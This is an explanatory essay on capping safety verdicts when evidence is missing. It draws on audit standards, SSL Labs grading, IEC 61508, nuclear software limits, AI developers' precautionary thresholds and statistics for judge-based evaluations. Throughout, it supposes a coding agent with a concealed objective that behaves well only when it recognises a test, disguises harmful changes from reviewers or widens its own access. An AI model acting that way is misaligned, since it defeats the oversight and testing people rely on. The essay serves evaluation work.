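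Whether zero is the right score depends on the claim. If the claim is about what a company has publicly committed to, nothing is unknown, since a policy that omits a practice contains no commitment to it. If the claim is about how well the company manages risk, zero is conservative and may be badly wrong. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong but undocumented practices could score below one with weaker practices and better documentation. They defend the score by saying they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. That is a reasonable basis for criticising a policy, but the score still doesn't measure the practice. Scores can also be too high, because the raters take commitments at face value. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised in its policy.

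The choice of evidence can also affect rankings. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in the policies, while other ratings also count things like safety research. The scores are for the policies as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic, for one, has since replaced the rated version.

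### The financial auditor's table

Financial auditors have to state one conclusion about a company's accounts even when some evidence is missing. They give an "unmodified", or clean, opinion if they have enough evidence that the accounts are free from material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. An international standard, ISA 705, covers other cases. Ireland's audit supervisor, IAASA, publishes the country's current version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026).

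The standard sorts problems by whether the auditor has found a misstatement or has been unable to get enough evidence to rule one out, and by whether the effects, or possible effects, are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive if the auditor judges that they are not confined to specific items in the accounts, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts at all.

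| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The accounts are misstated** | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| **The auditor cannot get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion is favourable with a stated exception. If the auditor has found an error, the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" the matter described. If evidence is missing, the wording becomes "except for the possible effects of", so the reader can tell from the word "possible" which row of the table applies. The standard rules out "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. An adverse opinion states that the accounts do not present the company's position fairly. In a disclaimer, the auditor expresses no opinion and explains why the evidence was insufficient. The auditor must also write that the company engaged it to audit the accounts,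 rather than that it audited them.

Each cell has an example about the coding agent. The two known failures in the top row are hypothetical, because the agent passed both checks.

| | Contained | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **Known failure** | Rollback takes six minutes instead of five: qualified | The agent can widen its own access: adverse |
| **Missing evidence** | Clean training: qualified | No concealed objective: disclaimer |

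The missing evidence about clean training has a limited effect. If the developer did train the agent on the company's tests, that would mainly undermine one result, the pass on those tests. The reviewers' findings from reading 200 changes would still stand. A concealed objective would affect more of the evidence. An agent with a hidden aim might have behaved well only because it recognised the trial, which would undermine the test results, the reviewers' findings and the agent's own explanations. The proof about the approval gate would still hold, since it concerns the gate's code and not the agent. But the possible effects are pervasive, so the overall result is a disclaimer.

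The auditor's table differs from Kleene's in the top-left cell. In Kleene's table, one known failure makes a conjunction false, whereas an auditor can report a contained failure as an exception to a favourable opinion. This works for accounts because readers can often correct for the error, especially as the auditor must state its size where practicable. It works for a safety criterion only if the criterion was not strictly required. A company that can accept a six-minute rollback should change the criterion to six minutes; otherwise, a verdict of "safe except for rollback" means the system is not safe.

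The missing-evidence row and the steps an auditor must take before relying on it are more useful for safety verdicts. Being unable to carry out one procedure does not matter if another provides enough evidence. For example, the coding agent's assessor could write new tests that the developer has never seen and compare the agent's results on the old and new ones. Similar results would make the exception about clean training largely unnecessary, even if the training records stayed confidential. If the audited company's management restricts access to evidence, the auditor must ask it to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must normally tell the people who oversee it and look for other evidence. If the gap remains and could be pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A refusal may also affect the auditor's assessment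 of the risk of fraud.

IAASA's version also covers two situations that a criterion-by-criterion table misses. First, in extremely rare cases, an auditor may have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties and still have to disclaim an opinion because of how the uncertainties might interact. Second, even when the auditor gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, the report must describe any other matter that would have required a modification. TTCN-3 is weaker on the second point, because the stored reason for an "inconclusive" is lost when a "fail" overwrites it.

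An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on a single item in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer. Unless the law requires it, the report also cannot include the usual section on the audit's most important matters, which could make the accounts seem more credible than they are. By analogy, the coding agent's assessor could publish the eight passes as results but could not call the agent "safe as regards permissions" under the same heading as a disclaimer.

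The analogy is weakest on how often assessors would issue disclaimers. Most companies get a clean opinion, so a disclaimer warns readers that something unusual has happened. If assessors disclaimed whenever they could not rule out a concealed objective, they would disclaim on every capable agent, and readers would soon ignore the disclaimers. The standard does allow an auditor to disclaim an opinion on a company's results for the year and still give a clean opinion on its financial position at year end, provided the auditor does not disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole. An assessor could likewise give no opinion on unsupervised use but give one on use with human approval of every change. That second opinion would depend on how reliably the approvers catch harmful changes.

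## When should missing evidence cap the verdict?

If assessors disclaimed an opinion on every capable agent, their customers would have nothing to act on, while an average can hide a serious gap. A verdict cap falls between the two. The assessor rates the system as usual and then applies a rule such as "while this evidence is missing, the verdict can be no better than *V*". When several caps apply, the lowest one decides:

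final verdict = min(rating, cap₁, cap₂, …)

A bad result elsewhere can still lower the verdict, but good results elsewhere can't lift it above the cap.

### A grade for web servers

SSL Labs, a free service from the security company Qualys, grades how well a web server encrypts its connections. It inspects the site's certificate, which vouches for the site's identity, and scores three categories of configuration, according to F5's *Improving Your SSL Labs Test Grade*. Since January 2020 it has given at most a B to any server that accepts TLS 1.0 or 1.1, two outdated versions of the encryption protocol. Qualys' *SSL Labs Grade Change for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 Protocols* (2018) gives sample grades:

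| Rest of the configuration | Old versions off | Old versions on |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings, protected against forced downgrades | A+ | B |
| No warnings, no such protection | A | B |
| Some warnings, no such protection | A− | B |

This weakness would barely affect an average weighted by use. When Qualys announced the change, the old versions accounted for 0.36 to 1.2 per cent of connections in the major browsers.

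Qualys' *Announcing SSL Labs Grading Changes for 2017* (2016) capped the grade at C for servers that support RC4, an old cipher, even if modern browsers never use it there. SSL Labs gives a server with a revoked certificate an F. Certificate View, another Qualys product, does not apply that penalty, according to Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process*, so the two products can grade the same server differently.

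Caps also change over time. In 2015 SSL Labs lowered the limit for servers without TLS 1.2 from B to C, and some servers lost a grade although nothing about them had changed. Qualys defended the decision in *Increased Penalty When TLS 1.2 Is Not Supported* (2015), arguing that TLS 1.0 was still vulnerable to known attacks. It also admitted that it should have announced the change, and promised at least a month's notice in future. A capped verdict is therefore hard to interpret unless the report gives the version of the rules that produced it.

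SSL Labs applies these caps when it finds a weakness. Safety engineers also apply them when they have too little evidence of strength.

### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only when needed, SIL 1 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each further level is ten times stricter.

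A system needs adequate hardware, software and protection against mistakes in design, installation and use. Its safety integrity level (SIL) is the lowest level it reaches on any of the three. In *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a product that reaches SIL 2 for hardware and for protection against mistakes. Its maker has demonstrated only SIL 1 for the software, so it can claim only SIL 1 for the product.

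Engineers calculate the hardware's probability of failure from the failure rates of its components, but those rates may be too optimistic, so the standard also limits the hardware level according to how the hardware is built and how well its makers understand it. These "architectural constraints" may allow only SIL 2 even if the calculation indicates SIL 3.

The table below shows part of the rule. A component counts as well understood if its ways of failing are well defined, its behaviour under a fault can be completely determined, and there is enough dependable data on its failures. If any of these is missing, the stricter columns apply. "One spare" means the subsystem still works after one dangerous failure.

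| Safe failure fraction | Well understood, no spare | Well understood, one spare | Less understood, no spare | Less understood, one spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Here, missing knowledge about a component lowers the SIL it can support by exactly one level if its safe failure fraction is below 99 per cent. The maker can regain that level by adding a redundant component. For example, a smart sensor, which usually counts as less understood, may have a safe failure fraction of 85 per cent. One such sensor supports SIL 1, but two sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown, support SIL 2.

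The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either harmless or dangerous but detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ is a failure rate, and the subscripts stand for safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that comparing products by this fraction can be misleading because it is a relative measure. Suppose a sensor's three rates are 60, 25 and 15 failures per billion hours, which gives 85 per cent. A second sensor has the same dangerous failure rates but a safe failure rate of 110. Its fraction is 135/150, or 90 per cent, so its limit is one level higher, although it fails more often and is no less dangerous. The standard prevents one way of raising the fraction like this by excluding failures that have no effect, as exida's *the architectural constraint blind side* notes.

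### The nuclear limit on software claims

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies a stricter cap to computers that protect nuclear plants. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a plant operator should generally claim a failure probability no better than about 0.3 per demand for such a system. To claim less, the operator needs evidence that the developers followed excellent practice throughout, and independent checks of the finished product. How far the claim can go then depends on the system's safety class:

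| Safety class | Initial claim | Best claim if the assessment criteria are met |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

No single computer-based system may claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, however good its evidence looks. The amount of testing required partly explains this limit. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 99 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, that chance must be at most 0.01 when *p* is exactly 1 in 10,000, so *n* has to be about 46,000, with no failures. A claim ten times stronger needs ten times as many tests. Each test must represent a realistic demand on the plant and start with the system in the same state.

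The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software is less absolute in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), a common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries. It tells assessors to treat claims below 1 in 10,000 with "extreme caution". ONR also accepts that better engineering techniques might one day justify a lower figure.

The two nuclear documents caution against combining weak systems to get round the limit. If failures were independent, four systems that each fail once in ten demands would all fail together once in 10,000 demands. But programs written for the same purpose may fail on the same inputs, so the task force rules out using four weak computer systems in place of one strong one. IEC 61508 gives more credit for redundant hardware. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a SIL 2 channel and a SIL 1 channel in parallel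 achieve SIL 3.

When the evidence falls short, an operator can sometimes make a weaker claim, as happened with Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the software in the reactor's main protection system was meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the operator's whole safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing after licensing supported it with high confidence.

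### How much a little doubt costs

Some of the reasoning about Sizewell B seemed to be that, since we are reasonably confident the system is better than 1 in 10,000, we can treat the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such an argument holds.

Let *P* be the system's unknown probability of failing on a demand. An expert has confidence 1 − *x* that *P* is at most *y*, leaving doubt *x*, and says nothing else about *P*. The probability of failure on the next demand is then the average of *P* over everything the expert considers possible, and we can find its largest possible value in three steps.

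1. With probability 1 − *x*, *P* lies between 0 and *y*. The worst it can be is *y*, which contributes (1 − *x*)*y* to the average.
2. With probability *x*, *P* lies above *y*. The worst it can be is 1, meaning that the system always fails, which contributes *x*.
3. The total is (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, or *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If we are 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, then *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.001, and the bound is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the failure probability is at most about 1.1 per cent. This is eleven times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt about the claim.

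To support 1 in 1,000, the expert must start from a stronger claim. Setting the bound equal to 0.001 and solving for *x* gives *x* = (0.001 − *y*)/(1 − *y*):

| Stronger claim *y* | Confidence needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.901% |
| Never fails | 99.9% |

Even an expert who believes the system is perfect needs to be 99.9 per cent confident in that belief. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be practically useful on its own.

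Successful operation lowers the bound quickly. If an expert is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000 (0.05 per cent), the bound starts at about 1.05 per cent. It falls to 0.30 per cent after one successful demand, 0.085 per cent after ten and 0.057 per cent after fifty. The first success lowers it so much because it rules out a system that always fails. The bound never drops below 0.05 per cent unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults, which might be reasonable for a simple, formally verified program.

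These improvements require tests that represent real use and a reliable way of detecting failures. An agent with a concealed objective could make the tests unrepresentative by behaving well whenever it recognises one. Suppose the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the coding agent has no such objective, and that an agent without one would make at most one harmful change in 1,000. If an agent with a concealed objective would pass every trial, clean trials cannot reduce the remaining 1 per cent doubt. They can even increase it, because an agent without a concealed objective sometimes fails by mistake. If it makes one harmful change in 1,000, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of passing a thousand trials in a row. After a thousand clean trials, the doubt would then be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.37), or about 2.7 per cent. This is a mathematical reason to cap the verdict, however many more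 tests of the same kind the agent passes.

### Which direction is cautious?

Which estimate is cautious depends on the claim, as with METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score is cautious when the claim is that a model is reliable, but not when the claim is that it lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and fails 40, while the test equipment breaks down on the other 20. A company that wants a dependable security tester should count those 20 as failures, for a score of 40. An evaluator who wants to show that the model could not help an attacker should count them as successes, for a score of 60, and must also consider that the model might have scored higher with better tools or more attempts.

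Capping a verdict limits how much success the assessor may assume when the verdict is "reliable" and how little capability they may assume when it is "harmless".

The direction can change even between two questions about the same system. Bishop and colleagues warn that a conservative figure for one demand is not generally conservative for other measures. Squaring the 1.1 per cent figure from above, for example, understates the worst-case chance of two failures in a row. It gives 0.01099², or about 0.012 per cent, but the doubt concerns the system as a whole. If the system always fails, it fails both times, so the worst case is slightly over 1 per cent, more than 80 times the estimate. For the chance of surviving 100 demands, the same shortcut is too pessimistic. It gives (1 − 0.01099)¹⁰⁰, or 33 per cent, whereas the true worst case is 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

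### Precautionary thresholds at AI companies

Leading AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. When tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, some companies act as though it has, which caps the verdict at "needs stronger safeguards".

Anthropic capped a verdict because of missing evidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explained that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic therefore activated stronger protection against theft of the model and stronger filters against misuse for such weapons. It could still rule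 out the need for the next level of safeguards on Opus 4, and for the new safeguards on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, so it did not apply the cap to those verdicts.

OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

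Evaluators may label a model "High" because they found that it has the capability, or because they decided to treat it as High when tests could not rule the capability out. Someone who later compares two "High" models cannot tell from the label whether tests showed the capability in both, in one or in neither. Adding the basis to the label, as in "High (demonstrated)" or "High (not ruled out)", would solve this.

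A verdict can also rest partly on a forecast, as in Anthropic's amended securities filing of 10 November 2026. The company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected. It based the decision on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". (METR disputes how Anthropic's August risk report described the acceleration.) Tests of current models could neither confirm nor refute such a verdict, so a suitable label would be "met (expected)".

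In the 2025 and 2026 model releases, precaution required some effort from the companies and inconvenienced some users, but the models still went on sale. A cap that blocked a release would give the developer a much stronger reason to argue that the evidence was sufficient. The developer also decides when it "cannot rule out" a capability, and none of these announcements included a probability threshold for that decision. Whether the cap applies therefore depends on an interested party's judgment, and an outsider who wants to rely on it needs to know what result the developer would have accepted as ruling the capability out.

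### What a cap hides

The most obvious drawback of a cap is that it hides differences between servers. In the SSL Labs table, servers that would otherwise have earned A+, A and A− all get a B. One hosting provider complained in a comment on Qualys' announcement that it had dropped TLS 1.0 long ago and kept 1.1 only for customers with older browsers, yet it would get the same grade as a server that accepted both. The owner of a capped server also has less reason to fix smaller faults, because doing so can't improve the grade.

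The remedy is to publish both the capped and uncapped ratings. SSL Labs already tells users why it has capped a grade. Writing the grade as "B (A+ before the cap for TLS 1.0)" would also show differences between servers with the same capped grade. For a safety verdict, the uncapped rating should come second and in less prominent type, because a developer would otherwise be tempted to advertise it.

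Caps can distort calculations too. Nuclear engineers estimate a plant's overall risk by combining the failure probabilities of many parts. For most parts they use best estimates, but for software they often use deliberately pessimistic figures. In a research report for ONR, the ATLAS consortium of risk consultants warns that this can skew the results and make software failures appear to dominate. An operator might then spend money on software when it would do more good elsewhere. ONR's guide partly deals with this by allowing one figure, with 95 to 99 per cent confidence, for justifying the system and a best estimate for the overall risk calculation. An AI evaluator could likewise cap a release verdict but use a best estimate to decide which risk to study next.

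Lundteigen and Rausand question the basis for the levels in the IEC 61508 table and whether such rules might give false comfort, although they conclude that the constraints are a useful way to preserve good practice. Their earlier *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009) examines whether the constraints have their intended effect. False comfort is a particular danger when people read a ceiling as a rating, for example by taking "no better than SIL 2" to mean that a system has reached SIL 2.

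One way to justify a cap is to show that the capped verdict would still be acceptable if the missing claim were false. The Sizewell B claim passed a version of this test, because the plant's safety case showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough given the second protection system. The stated purpose of SSL Labs' B is to encourage owners to upgrade. A rough penalty is good enough for that, even though the grade doesn't correspond to any particular use that is safe with TLS 1.0 and unsafe with something worse.

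### When the evidence may never arrive

A cap that lifts only when a program has checked the criterion is permanent if no program can check it. The concealed-objective criterion would then limit every coding agent to supervised use, and developers would gain nothing from reducing doubt about whether an agent meets it.

A permanent cap isn't always a fault. ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 has a long history, and designers have adapted to it by adding other kinds of protection. When a plant's most important functions need several different safety systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects at least one of the others to work without one. The limit has moved the burden of proof to something engineers can assess more easily.

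But a cap can also depend on the kind of evidence behind a criterion. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, kept the old table and added a second route for components with 90 per cent confidence in their failure data, as exida's *What Architectural Constraints Does My Device Meet, and What Does it Mean?* (2016) explains. Lundteigen and Rausand note that this route drops the safe failure fraction but requires extensive field data. A manufacturer can therefore use better evidence in place of the safe failure fraction.

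The company with the coding agent could define three verdicts. "Test copy only" keeps the agent away from live systems. "Supervised use" requires an engineer to read every change before approving it. "Routine use" lets the engineer approve changes in batches after reading a sample, which still satisfies the approval-gate criterion. The caps would then depend on the support:

| Support for a criterion | Best verdict allowed |
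|---|---|
| Machine-checked | Routine use |
| Judged, with a measured and acceptable error rate | Routine use |
| Judged, with an unknown error rate | Supervised use |
| Attested | Supervised use |
| Unassessed, although an adequate method exists | Test copy only |
| Unassessed, with no adequate method yet | Supervised use |

The fifth row is stricter than the sixth to discourage developers from skipping tests that they expect to fail. If the company could get "supervised use" without checking the permissions criterion, it would get a better verdict by skipping the check than by finding that the agent can delete the backups.

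Under these rules, the six machine-checked criteria do not cap the verdict. The two judged criteria limit the agent to supervised use until the company plants harmful changes and false explanations among the reviewers' samples and measures how many the reviewers miss. The developer's assertion about clean training also limits the agent to supervised use, but the company could replace the assertion with results on new tests. The concealed-objective criterion falls in the last row. A convincing trial with planted objectives, as described earlier, could lift that cap, because the criterion would then count as judged with a measured error rate.

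"Supervised use" must still be acceptable if the agent has a concealed objective, and that depends on how many harmful changes the engineers stop when they review its work. Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent confident that at most one change in 1,000 would be harmful. By the formula above, the worst-case share of harmful changes before approval is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 5.1 per cent. If the engineers stop 98 per cent of them, about 0.1 per cent of all changes would be harmful and go live. If the agent designs harmful changes to escape notice and the engineers stop only half, the figure is about 2.5 per cent. A company that cannot tolerate that rate should lower the cap to "test copy only".

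The assessor could report the result as follows:

> The agent is acceptable for supervised use only. It passed eight of ten criteria, but the verdict is limited because the reviewers' error rate is unknown, the developer's statement about training is unverified, and nobody has assessed whether the agent has a concealed objective. The verdict assumes that the approving engineers stop at least 98 per cent of harmful changes, including disguised ones.

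## What does a confidence interval cover, and what does it leave out?

The verdict on the coding agent now depends on rates, such as the share of its changes that are harmful and the share of harmful changes that the engineers stop. An assessor estimates each rate from a limited number of cases and usually reports it with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The standard interval allows only for error caused by chance differences between the sampled cases and the rest. The estimate can also be wrong because whoever judged the cases made mistakes, or because some cases have no result.

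### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent test runs without a violation. As with the nuclear tests, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true violation rate is *p*. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

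| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred clean runs therefore support a claim of "at most about 1 per cent". At that limit, an agent making 1,000 changes a week would make about ten harmful ones.

The "95 per cent" describes the method. If many assessors tested agents in this way, at least 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out, people often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that this particular interval contains the true rate. That probability requires a prior, meaning a statement of how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, the upper limit after 300 clean runs is still about 1.0 per cent. But an assessor who suspects that the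 agent is behaving well only during the trial has a very different prior. (The nuclear engineers' conservative bound starts from a doubt of that kind, so it can be much higher on the same evidence.)

The interval also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing in the same scenario, the assessor would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be 9.5 per cent.

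### Small test sets and the normal approximation

Many published error bars for AI evaluations use a formula that treats the average score as normally distributed:

*s* ± 1.96 √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

Here *s* is the observed share of successes or failures. If *s* measures failures and there are none, both *s* and the square root are 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. An evaluator who followed the formula would report complete certainty after three runs without a failure.

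Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on 80,000 simulated test sets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. That figure is an average over all possible success rates, and the formula does much worse when failures are rare, as they should be in a safety test. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, 100 runs will contain no failures about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the interval will then miss the true rate.

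Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard software includes, for small test sets. They do not object to the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. If a system has no failures in 100 runs, the Wilson interval for its failure rate is 0 to 3.7 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, such as several about the same passage of text. A common adjustment for grouping still gave intervals that were too narrow on small test sets, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size.

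Official advice is less specific about the formula. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators. The document calls for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian kind). It also recommends running several trials per question and says evaluators should adjust prompts on a separate set of questions from those used for the final result. Without that separation, an interval around the final score doesn't account for the effect of choosing the prompt that happened to work best.

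### When the tests differ from real use

All these intervals treat the test runs as a random sample of the work the agent will do. The reviewers' 200 changes were a random sample of the trial, so they support claims about the trial. Whether they also support claims about the live systems depends on how similar those systems are to the trial.

Suppose 300 clean runs put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the violation rate for the kinds of task in the test, but 10 per cent of real tasks are of other kinds. If nothing is known about how the agent performs on those, the worst case is a violation on every one. The overall limit is then 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9 per cent, and more runs of the original tests cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

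A statistical model can account for part of the difference between test and use. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. They estimate the wider figure with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. This helps when the benchmark is a fair sample of the wider set, but it can't account for kinds of task the benchmark leaves out, or for an agent that behaves differently because it has noticed signs of a test. The international guidance warns about such signs and adds that an AI model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

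### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Evaluators often use a language model to decide whether each run contains a violation. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it catches, and its specificity is the share of safe runs that it correctly passes. If θ is the true violation rate, the judge will report a rate of

*r* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

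θ = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge catches 60 per cent of violations, wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe runs, and reports violations in 5 per cent of runs, the corrected violation rate is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 6.8 per cent. In 10,000 runs, that would mean 678 violations. The judge would catch 407 of them and wrongly flag 93 safe runs, for a total of 500 flags, or 5 per cent of runs.

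Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. In the example, the judge's raw figure is too high if fewer than about 2.4 per cent of runs contain violations, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too low above that point. An assessor therefore needs some idea of the true rate before calling the raw figure conservative.

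The same reasoning changes the rule of three. If a judge catches only 60 per cent of violations and flags nothing in *n* runs, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.6*n*). Three hundred runs without a flag then give an upper limit of about 1.7 per cent, the same as 180 clean runs with a perfect judge.

So far, the judge's error rates have been exact. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from cases that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Write *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, and suppose people labelled *m*₀ safe runs and *m*₁ runs with violations. The variance of the corrected rate is then roughly

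[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Lee and colleagues build their interval on this formula, with small adjustments to the inputs for small samples. For 10,000 judged runs in the example, the results are:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treat the judge's 5% as correct | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Correct it, using 100 safe runs and 100 violations | 0.7% to 9.8% |
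| Correct it, using 1,000 safe runs and 100 violations | 5.1% to 8.4% |

The uncorrected interval is narrow and does not contain 6.8 per cent. The second interval is wide because one false alarm in 100 safe runs is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 4 per cent, most of the judge's flags would be false alarms. Labelling more safe runs would narrow this interval a great deal, while judging more runs would barely narrow it.

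In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a less accurate judge, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, except where false positives and false negatives happened to cancel out. Corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time. But a corrected estimate can still be less precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent before using the judge can improve precision. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

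### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe it for any machine-learning prediction. For a rate, the formula is

estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − people's rate, both on the small set)

The term in brackets, called the rectifier, measures how far the judge is off on average. Suppose the judge flags 5 per cent of 10,000 runs, and people label another 500 chosen at random. The people find 34 violations, or 6.8 per cent. The judge flags 25 of the same 500 (5 per cent), of which 20 are violations and five are false alarms. The judge's rate is therefore 1.8 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 5 + 1.8, or 6.8 per cent.

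The human labels alone would give the same estimate here, but a wider interval. Their 95 per cent interval depends on how much the labels vary, and goes from 4.6 to 9.0 per cent. The prediction-powered interval depends mostly on how much the judge and the people *disagree*, which they do in only 19 of the 500 runs. It goes from 5.0 to 8.6 per cent. To get an interval that narrow from human labels alone, people would have to read about 790 runs. (These figures use the normal approximation, which is tolerable with 34 violations but would not be with two.)

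A poor judge makes the method less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number λ chosen from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and λ = 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone.

Which correction is better depends on how the evaluator chose the runs for people to label. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples if those runs are a random subset. But violations are rare, and evaluators often collect extra ones to learn how the judge handles them. Suppose half of the labelled runs contain violations. The judge in the example would miss 40 per cent of the violations and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other runs, so its rate on the labelled set would be 19.5 points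 too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 19.5 points to the judge's overall rate of 5 per cent and give 24.5 per cent, although the true rate is 6.8. The correction from sensitivity and specificity avoids this mistake because it estimates each error rate separately.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one set of runs to another, and they may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when an evaluator measures a judge's errors on one model and reuses them for another. He measures a judge's quality by *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Because the correction divides by *J*, a small error in *J* has a large effect when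 *J* is small. In one comparison, the corrected interval made the better model look clearly worse.

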